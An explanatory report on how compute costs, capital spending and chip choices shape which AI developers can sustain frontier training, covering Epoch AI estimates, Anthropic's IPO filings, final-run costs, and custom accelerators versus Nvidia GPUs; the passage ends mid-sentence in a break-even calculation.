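# How compute costs and capital spending affect which AI developers can keep up with frontier training

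## Frontier training, its compute and how the cost appears in company accounts

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training means finding good values for the parameters. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the software uses a score for each attempt to adjust the parameters. Inference means running the trained model to answer users.

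Frontier developers are organisations that train models at or near the highest current capability. Training and inference both use compute, which means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation done with it. Nearly all of this compute comes from accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs, known as GPUs, on the open market. Google and Amazon design custom accelerators, the TPU and Trainium respectively, mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and spending, counted roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025. Nvidia made about half of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and its H100 sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022. Analysts still use the H100 as a unit, so a developer with a million "H100-equivalents" has chips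 that together match a million H100s.

### Why better models have needed more compute

The work of training grows with the size of the model and with the amount of text. A standard approximation for the first and longest stage is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Each parameter costs about two operations per token for the prediction and four for the correction. As an illustration, a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 of them finish in about 35 days. Doubling both the model and the text quadruples the work.

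Developers have accepted the rising cost of training because larger runs have kept producing better models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. The chip performance a dollar buys has also risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the growth in computation, so most of the increase has come from higher spending and a smaller part from better chips.

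Developers have also lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but this growth is nearing its end. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being economical beyond about nine months, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods, and it expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. After that, growth in the computation used to train a single model will depend more on how many chips a developer can use at once.

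### How to measure training pace

Training pace is how fast a developer increases the compute it uses to train new models and how often it produces better ones. Compute per model is the most direct measure, but leading companies rarely publish it, and Epoch AI's data on closed models are sparse after early 2025.

Research compute per year is a broader measure that covers all the compute a developer uses to make models, from experiments and synthetic data to unreleased models and the final training runs of released ones. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. A company could therefore match the compute of a rival's final training run but still run far fewer experiments to work out what should go into it.

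The time between models is the easiest measure to observe, but it is also the easiest to misread because a developer can release small updates often, so it is useful only alongside a measure of capability. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A developer has to improve at about that rate to keep pace.

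### Who owns the capacity and who rents it

Google builds data centres for its own services and also rents capacity to other companies through its cloud business. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google held around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about five million H100-equivalents. However, about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business, and Google DeepMind, its frontier laboratory, shares the rest with search, advertising and other services.

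Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, own data centres for their own products. Meta needs many of its chips for choosing the posts and advertisements its users see. Its planned Hyperion site in Louisiana is designed for five gigawatts, as Quartz (2026) reported. SpaceX put $7.72 billion of capital spending into AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Neither company follows this model completely any more, because Meta began signing large rental deals with Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave in late 2025, and SpaceX now rents one of its Memphis data centres to Anthropic.

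Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their capacity, mainly from hyperscalers, the companies that build very large data centres for themselves or for cloud customers. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic identified a risk that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and also compete with it, could serve their own needs first. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's response, a programme to lease chips directly and have partners run them in dedicated sites.

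Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that each laboratory actually used, whoever owned it, look like this for December 2025:

| Developer | Position | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents most capacity | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Parent owns a cloud | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | Rents most capacity | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
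| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Parent owns data centres for its products | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | Parent owns data centres for its products | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been using more hardware. OpenAI owned very little hardware but was using about as much as DeepMind, which is part of Google, the world's largest owner of it.

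### What a gigawatt costs

The industry describes data centres by their electrical power, because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly what a million American homes draw. How much computation a gigawatt supports depends on the chips. OpenAI's capacity grew about threefold during 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing power rose more than fourfold because newer chips do more with each watt.

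In October 2026 the brokerage Bernstein put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $34.6–39.5 billion, depending on the chips, as reported in 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Data centres using Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems were at the top of the range, and those using OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, were towards the bottom. In May, Epoch AI had estimated a similar up-front cost of $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run (*The finances of AI*).

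The agreement is partly luck, because the estimates cover different things. Epoch AI priced a gigawatt of computing equipment, based on an older Nvidia system. Bernstein's June estimate, which 卜 described in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, took a gigawatt for the whole site and assumed that the racks of chips use 78% of it. That allowed for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, which, with about $15 billion for buildings, power and cooling equipment, came to some $47 billion. By October Bernstein had cut the rack price to $7.52 million, mostly because it had changed its assumptions about memory. At the June rack count, that cut removes $5.6 billion from the total. An estimate that changes this much in four months is reliable for little more than the order of magnitude. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) puts Nvidia's own 2025 figure higher, at $50–60 billion.

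Electricity is a small part of the bill. With the prices and usage rates in Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of equipment uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year, out of a full yearly cost of $8.5 billion when the purchase price is spread over the life of the assets. The lifespan of the chips matters much more. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

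### How the money passes through the accounts

Capital spending is money that a company pays for long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Operating costs cover what the company uses up during the year, including electricity, salaries and cloud rental. A purchase of chips does not reduce profit on the day of payment. The company charges a share of the price against each year of the asset's expected life, and that yearly share is depreciation. Leaving aside interest and tax,

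profit = revenue − operating costs − depreciation

free cash flow = cash from operations − capital spending

A lease gives a company the use of a particular asset for a fixed period in return for regular payments. "Compute commitment" is a wider term for any contract to pay for future computing capacity, often even if the customer doesn't use it.

Suppose a hypothetical developer can either buy or rent a $10 billion cluster, which is about a quarter of a gigawatt at Epoch AI's price. The cluster lasts five years and is then worth nothing, and electricity and staff cost the same either way. The developer can pay the full price in cash on the first day, or sign an ordinary five-year cloud contract with a rent that repays the owner's outlay plus a return. Epoch AI's model spreads the cost of servers over their life by charging 24% of the purchase price each year, so the rent here is $2.4 billion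 a year, which gives the owner an annual return of about 6.4%.

| Illustrative effect, $ billion | Bought outright | Rented for five years |
|---|---|---|
| First-year profit | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| First-year free cash flow | −10.0 | −2.4 |
| Free cash flow in each later year | 0 | −2.4 |
| Total paid over five years | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Still owed after the first year | 0 | 9.6 |

If the cluster earns $4 billion a year after electricity and staff costs, the buyer reports a first-year profit of $2 billion and free cash flow of minus $6 billion. The tenant reports $1.6 billion for both profit and free cash flow. The buyer looks more profitable but much shorter of cash, even though the two companies run identical machines.

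A company that rents for a fixed term still bears the risk that the chips become outdated early. After three years, the buyer's accounts still carry the cluster at $4 billion, and the tenant still owes $4.8 billion in rent. By Epoch AI's count, leading chips have stayed in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after their release, though they remain useful for inference after that. Accounting rules treat some real leases much like a purchase with borrowed money.

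Anthropic's IPO filing shows how compute costs appear in the accounts of a large developer that rents its computing capacity. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $482 million on property and equipment and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun and had not affected its profit or free cash flow. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amended filing in November put all its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Press reports in October had given different totals, from $542 billion upwards, partly because they counted different sets of contracts.

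Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter ran at close to $40 billion a year, and the payments due over the following twelve months are well above that. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their usage at little or no notice. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) identified this mismatch as the main danger in the arrangement.

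Even two developers that both rent their compute can have accounts that are hard to compare. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic books all of the revenue and pays for the compute. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from such sales of its own models and did not pay for the compute, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. A sale of the same size therefore added more to Anthropic's reported revenue and compute costs than to OpenAI's.

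### From ability to pay to a place at the frontier

Anthropic told investors that its ability to build frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", but a developer has to go through several steps to turn money into a better model. It raises the money from customers, lenders or shareholders and signs contracts for chips, buildings and power. It waits for the capacity to come into service, then divides it between its users and its researchers. The researchers have to use their share to produce a better model, and the developer has to earn enough from that model to pay for the next round.

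A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. A developer that runs short of money may therefore keep up its pace of training for a while on capacity it has already secured. These lead times also prevent a developer that suddenly gets money from catching up immediately.

Extra spending may also eventually buy less compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled. In a deliberately simple case from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute and would hold about 80% within five years if these growth rates continued. Long before then, a developer's growth would depend on how many chips the industry could make, and a larger budget would mostly go toward outbidding others for the same capacity.

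## What a frontier developer spends its money on

A frontier developer spends its money on research compute, inference, staff, and other costs such as marketing, administration and legal work. Until recently, outsiders could estimate only a small part of this spending, the cost of the final training run behind a published model. Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since published accounts to sell shares, and those accounts cover much more of the total.

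### The cost of one run, 2016 to 2023

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated what developers spent on 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Developers seldom published their costs, so the researchers worked out the chip-hours each run took and priced them in different ways.

Their first method treats the developer as the owner of the hardware. Chips lose value as better ones reach the market, so the cost of a run is the value its chips lose while the run lasts, plus the electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year. For a short run this comes to roughly

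hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and the value per chip includes its share of the servers and network. At $30,000 per chip, an hour of use costs about $1.10.

The second method multiplies the chip-hours by what cloud companies charged for them. Its estimates are about twice as high as the first method's on average. Cottier and colleagues think they are too high for most frontier models, because the developers usually owned their hardware or rented it at private rates.

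They applied a third method, which adds the cost of experiments, failed attempts and research staff pay, to only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. For most of these models, they assumed that a typical contributor listed on the research paper spent a fifth of a working year on the model, at a full-time cost of $330,000 a year including company shares.

The cost of a frontier run grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 by the first method (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 times a year by the rental method. The two methods agree on growth but differ by a factor of two on level, so the growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any particular model. GPT-4's run was the most expensive in the data, at $40 million. The developer needed hardware that cost about $800 million to buy, but the run's cost includes only the part of that value it used up, and the chips still had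 most of their useful life left when it ended.

For the four models in the third method, computing hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Excluding equity reduces the staff portion to 19–33%, so the result depends heavily on how one values a young company's stock.

Later evidence has undermined the third method the most. To account for experiments, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor they estimated at between 1.2 and 4. This implies that the final run accounts for at least a quarter of the compute used to develop a model. Later estimates for whole companies are mostly closer to a tenth.

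### Why the final run is a poor measure of cost

Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. One of them, OpenAI, spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5, and the rest paid for experiments and other development work.

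| Developer | Research compute, $ million | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 5,000 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | 141 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | 216 | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total research compute from the share prospectuses and matched it to models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for computation some months before a release. They then estimated the cost of each final run:

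cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Neither company disclosed its utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, or what it paid per hour. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% utilisation for the main stage of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random.

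Depending on those two unknowns, the illustrative model from the previous section, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would cost from about $140 million at the favourable end of both ranges to $670 million at the unfavourable end. The cost of reinforcement learning, the later stage based on scored attempts at tasks, is even harder to estimate. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

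MiniMax's higher share is largely due to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2% (interval 6.4% to 23.5%), but this is a lower bound because the research total still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high. The company disclosed what it paid outside suppliers for research compute but not the cost of hardware it owned, so its true total is larger and the final runs are a smaller part of it.

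All three shares also measure money, and the final run probably accounts for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. This is because engineers plan a final run to keep the chips in use, whereas experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait for the next job.

Even allowing for errors of this size, final runs took well under half of each company's research compute. The price of a final run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of becoming a frontier developer. A follower may be able to skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, but three companies are too few to show how much that saves.

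### Whole-company costs in 2025

Research compute is itself only part of the bill. Epoch AI put together a wider breakdown for the three developers with enough data:

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Q1–Q3 2025 | Z.ai, H1 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
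| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The percentages are shares of total costs. Research compute was the largest item at all three companies, although Anthropic spent about 30 times as much in total as either Chinese developer, over a longer period. The share spent on inference varied most. It was more than a quarter at Anthropic and almost nothing at Z.ai, which had few paying customers to serve.

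The Chinese figures come from the companies' own prospectuses, but they still need care. Denain and Wu's twelve-month figure for MiniMax's research compute is about the same as the nine-month figure here, so the two studies cannot have counted exactly the same things. Anthropic's column is less direct, because Epoch AI built it from press reports of company projections late in 2025 and derived the inference cost from a reported gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of 40%.

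Anthropic's later filings suggest that Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for the company's 2025 compute spending is reasonable. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company's business, puts compute and infrastructure costs at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of the year, which would leave about $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That is between the amounts Anthropic spent in the quarter before (about $2.0 billion) and the quarter after ($3.4 billion). These figures don't show how Anthropic divided the total between research and inference.

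### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Press accounts of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 seem to contradict each other. Kahn reported that in the first half of the year the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.945 billion as the total compute and infrastructure expense for the same six months, which is less than Kahn's figure for research alone.

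The figures probably come from classifying the same spending in two ways. A company can sort its costs by purpose, such as serving customers, research, selling and administration, or by kind, such as compute and staff. The $8.9 billion is a cost by kind and covers compute for every purpose. The $9.7 billion appears to be the whole research and development expense, a cost by purpose that includes researchers' pay. The totals support this inference. Revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion imply costs of $17.0 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research leaves $4.9 billion, a plausible amount for selling, administration and other costs.

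Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of the $8.9 billion went on serving customers. A full third would be $3.0 billion. If the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers consisted entirely of compute, the share would be 27%. Research compute was therefore probably between $6.0 billion and $6.5 billion, and the other items follow by subtraction:

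| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (derived) | $ billion | Share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 6.0–6.5 | 35–38% |
| Compute for serving customers | 2.4–3.0 | 14–18% |
| Research staff and other research costs | 3.2–3.7 | 19–22% |
| Selling, administration and the rest | 4.3–4.9 | 25–29% |

Compute as a whole fell from about 70% of Anthropic's costs in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate to 53% in the first half of 2026. Spending on compute rose steeply, but staff, selling and other costs grew faster. Some of that growth used no cash. Sacra's figures imply that share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions totaled about $3.1 billion in the third quarter, including about $2 billion from matching donations.

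The company's net losses are a poor measure of its spending. Its third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose with the value of the company. The operating loss, which excludes those changes, was $567 million. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, nonetheless attributed the net loss largely to computing costs.

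OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are less detailed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, drawing on press reports of the audited statement, puts OpenAI's costs at $34 billion and says close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. This gives only a rough idea of compute's share of the total, because OpenAI also used other suppliers and some of the payments to Microsoft may have been for other things.

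### The most expensive single run

No frontier developer has published the cost of its largest run in 2026, so estimates have to rely on older data or company totals. Cottier and colleagues started with GPT-4's $40 million cost in March 2023, applied growth of 2.4 times a year, and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Over almost four years, small changes in the growth rate greatly change the projection. The ends of their interval for that rate give $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion, while the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has since estimated for language models would give nearly $5 billion.

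Anthropic's spending makes the highest of these figures hard to believe, at least for that company. If final runs took 10% to 23% of its research compute, as they did at the companies Denain and Wu examined, Anthropic spent a total of $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion on final runs in the first half of 2026. It could have spent most of that on one large run or divided it among several models.

The upper limit for OpenAI in 2024 is firmer, because GPT-4.5's final training run cannot have cost more than the roughly $500 million estimated for all of the company's final runs that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024, which seems to have been too early for OpenAI.

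A reasonable central estimate for the cost of the largest training run at the end of 2026 is about $1 billion, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, partly because the methods measure different costs. The projection counts hardware depreciation during a run, whereas Anthropic's bill is mostly rent. Cottier and colleagues found that using rental prices gave figures about twice as high.

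Total compute spending has grown faster than the cost of single training runs in their series. It has risen about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Which costs are fixed in advance

A developer that rents chips under long contracts pays for a pool of capacity and divides it between researchers and customers. When customers use less, the developer can give their chips to the researchers, but it owes the same rent. Its spending therefore doesn't fit a simple model of the business in which research compute is a fixed cost and inference a variable one. That model does describe the chips' workload, since training a model takes the same compute whether a thousand people use it or a hundred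 million, while every answer uses some chip time.

Anthropic's first three quarters of 2026 show that compute costs follow sales only loosely in the short term. Sacra gives the revenue and the third-quarter costs. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, gives a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million, and Forlini reported that compute cost $5.6 billion that quarter. The first-quarter costs are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter costs.

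| $ billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute, all uses | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All other costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter, while its compute costs rose by $2.2 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion. Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its long-term capacity. Price cuts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

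A developer that underestimates demand and reserves too little capacity therefore has to buy more at short notice and at a higher price, or take chips away from research. If it overestimates demand, it pays for capacity that its customers do not need.

Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its customers have committed far less. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about a fifth of the payments it owes within a year. Usage-based fees brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest. The company has been offering business customers lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which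 would commit more of its revenue in advance, as its costs already are.

Staff costs are somewhere in between. A company can stop hiring within weeks, and the share-based part of pay doesn't use cash. But cutting researchers would also slow the work that the compute supports.

### How customers pay for research

Revenue can pay for research once it exceeds the cost of serving customers. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic had $1.8 billion of revenue left after paying for inference, enough to cover 44% of its research compute. MiniMax and Z.ai could each cover only about a tenth of theirs. Investors paid for the rest of the research compute, as well as staff and other costs.

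Anthropic's gross margin rose from a reported 40% in 2025 to 85% in the first half of 2026, a figure that also appears in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. At an 85% margin, an extra $1 billion of sales leaves $850 million for research and other costs, compared with $400 million at 40%. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after the cost of serving customers, which was more than its $9.7 billion research expense.

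Gross margin depends on what a company counts as the cost of serving customers, so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable. Revenue per dollar of total compute, including research compute, avoids that problem. It rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's cash flow supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at $3.9 billion for the first half, and Sacra puts operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for nine months, compared with minus $2 billion a year earlier. During those nine months, customers in effect paid for Anthropic's research as well as their own use of the models.

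A frontier developer can't simply keep the money left after serving customers as profit. According to Sacra, customers move work between Anthropic and OpenAI as new releases change which model does a task best. A developer that cut its research compute would look more profitable for a while, but would then risk losing the sales that paid for the research.

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion covered 38% of its spending, leaving an operating loss of $20.9 billion. According to Epoch AI, it then committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, nearly four times its 2025 revenue.

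## Custom accelerators compared with purchased GPUs

Two developers with the same budget can get very different amounts of compute, because the cost of an operation depends on the chip and on who sells it. A growing number of companies rent or buy Google's and Amazon's custom accelerators instead of Nvidia's GPUs. Chip prices alone are a poor basis for comparison, since chips also differ in speed, power draw and how much of their speed a developer can use.

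### The cost of useful computation

For one accelerator,

cost per useful operation = (a × P + E + B + O) ÷ (F × u × 31,536,000)

P is the purchase price, including the accelerator's share of the server, networking and storage. E is a year's electricity, B the yearly cost of the building with its power and cooling equipment, and O the yearly cost of operations such as staff and repairs. F is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is utilisation, and the last number is the seconds in a year. The factor a spreads the purchase price over the chip's life at the cost of capital, which is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. For a life of n years and a cost of capital r,

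a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Five years at 6.4% gives 0.24, the same yearly charge as in Epoch AI's cost model.

A hyperscaler pays $3.1 million for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected GPUs, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025). Networking and storage bring the total to $3.9 million, or about $54,000 per GPU. Patel and Nishball work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells cost models of AI hardware.

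The TPU example is Ironwood, Google's seventh generation. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) valued 400,000 of these chips at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each. Adding a quarter for networking and storage outside the racks, roughly the proportion in the Nvidia system, brings the price to $31,250 per chip.

The GB200 chip draws 1,200 watts, and the example uses 2 kilowatts per chip to include its share of the rest of the site's power. Anthropic's order of a million Ironwood TPUs corresponds to a little over a gigawatt, so the example uses 1.2 kilowatts per TPU. Epoch AI's model implies that electricity and operations cost about $900 a year per kilowatt. For the building, Wccftech reports that Morgan Stanley assumed $660 million per 100 megawatts over ten years, which is about $910 a year per kilowatt at a 6.4% cost of capital.

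DataCrunch, a cloud company, lists the GB200's peak speed as 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives 42.5 × 10¹⁸ for 9,216 Ironwood chips, or 4.6 × 10¹⁵ each. This comparison assumes 30% utilisation for both chips, which is Patel and colleagues' rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs.

| Per accelerator | GB200 | Ironwood TPU |
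|---|---|---|
| Price with networking and storage | $54,000 | $31,250 |
| Hardware cost per year | $13,000 | $7,500 |
| Electricity, operations and building per year | $3,600 | $2,200 |
| Total per year | $16,600 | $9,700 |
| Total per hour | $1.90 | $1.11 |
| Cost of 10²¹ useful operations | $351 | $222 |

Training the illustrative model from the first section, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would cost about $42 million on the GB200s and $27 million on the TPUs. The earlier estimate started at $140 million because it was based on the older H100, 16-bit numbers and rental prices.

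The hourly figures are close to SemiAnalysis's, which are $1.86 for a GB200 owned by a hyperscaler (*GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*) and $1.03 for an Ironwood owned by Google (*Internal vs external TCO*). This is only a partial check, since the largest inputs also come from SemiAnalysis. The building cost is less certain. Bernstein's figure of about $15 billion per gigawatt is more than twice Morgan Stanley's, and using it would raise both totals by about 14% without changing the gap between them.

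In this example the TPU does the same work for 37% less, so a given budget buys 58% more computation. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a 58% advantage equals a little over three months of growth. This lead is useful, but a rival with a larger budget could cancel it.

### Where a custom chip saves money

Hardware is nearly four-fifths of the GB200's yearly cost, and much of the hardware's price is Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it charges about four times what its products cost to make. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU inside the GB200, costs about $6,400 to make. It also estimates that Nvidia receives $33,000 to $42,000 for each B200 sold in a GB200 system, though that price also covers processors and other parts.

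Google also pays a margin on its TPUs, to Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a manufacturable chip and orders it from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that an Ironwood TPU costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 and Google about $12,000, excluding networking. Broadcom's margin is around 60%, so Google pays about 2.5 times Broadcom's cost. Nvidia earns its margin on more of the system, including the switches, network cards and cables, whereas Google can buy many of those parts separately.

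Amazon keeps more of the design work in-house, at its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, and pays its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, less than Google pays Broadcom. Epoch AI, citing SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of Trainium2 at about $4,000. The chip has about two-thirds the peak speed of an H100, which sold for more than $20,000.

A company that designs a chip for its own work can also leave out what it doesn't need. Trainium2 is behind Nvidia's systems in many ways, but SemiAnalysis argues that it offers a lot of memory bandwidth for its cost. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data, often limits how fast a model can generate text. Models generate a lot of text during reinforcement learning, so the chip suited Anthropic's plans. Anthropic was heavily involved in its design. Google has gone further by making separate eighth-generation chips for training (8t) and inference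 (8i).

Custom accelerators can also save money on networking. Each GB200 rack uses switches to connect its 72 GPUs at full speed. Each Ironwood chip instead links directly to six neighbours, and optical switches join groups of 64 chips into pods of up to 9,216. This layout needs fewer switches than most alternatives, and the operator can reroute traffic around a broken chip within seconds. But a larger group is more likely to contain a fault at any moment, and Patel and colleagues found that the benefit of adding chips shrinks as a group approaches 8,000.

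### Where a custom chip costs money

A company that designs its own accelerator has to pay for engineers, design tools and test chips before it has a usable product. It also has to write the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. Nvidia spreads these costs over millions of GPUs and many customers, while the company has to recover them from its own use of the chip.

Engineers then have to adapt each model. Ironwood multiplies numbers in a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and the software fills unused cells with zeros. In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the attention heads, which relate the words of a text to one another, are 128 numbers wide. They fill half the grid, so that part of the model can't use more than 50% of the chip's speed. Heads 64 numbers wide, as in OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss, lower the limit to 25%. GPUs work in smaller blocks and lose much less.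 According to Ibarra and colleagues, engineers need weeks to adapt a model whose dimensions fit the TPU, but a model with awkward dimensions needs new low-level code before it can even match its performance on a GPU.

A custom chip that arrives late can lose all of its advantage. Trillium, the TPU before Ironwood, came close to the H100's arithmetic speed two years after the H100 appeared, and Ironwood followed Nvidia's comparable generation by about a year. Google could tolerate the delay because its costs were low. A similar delay may do more harm against Nvidia's next system. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reported in July 2026 that early samples delivered five times as much inference per dollar as the GB200. That result covers one model, DeepSeek R1, and provides little evidence about training. Even so, a custom chip that beats the GB200 by 58% would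 be a poor investment if it arrived after a GPU with a fivefold gain.

GPUs can also become more efficient after purchase. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks, better software raised utilisation on a 128-GPU H100 cluster training a GPT-3-sized model from 34% to 54% during 2024, using the same chips. That reduces the cost of useful computation by 37%, as much as the TPU saves in the worked example.

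### How many chips a programme needs

A custom chip pays for itself when the savings on all the chips a company uses exceed the fixed cost of creating them:

break-even volume = fixed design and software cost ÷ saving per chip

The saving has to compare equal amounts of useful work. If a custom chip does a fraction q of the useful work of a GPU, then

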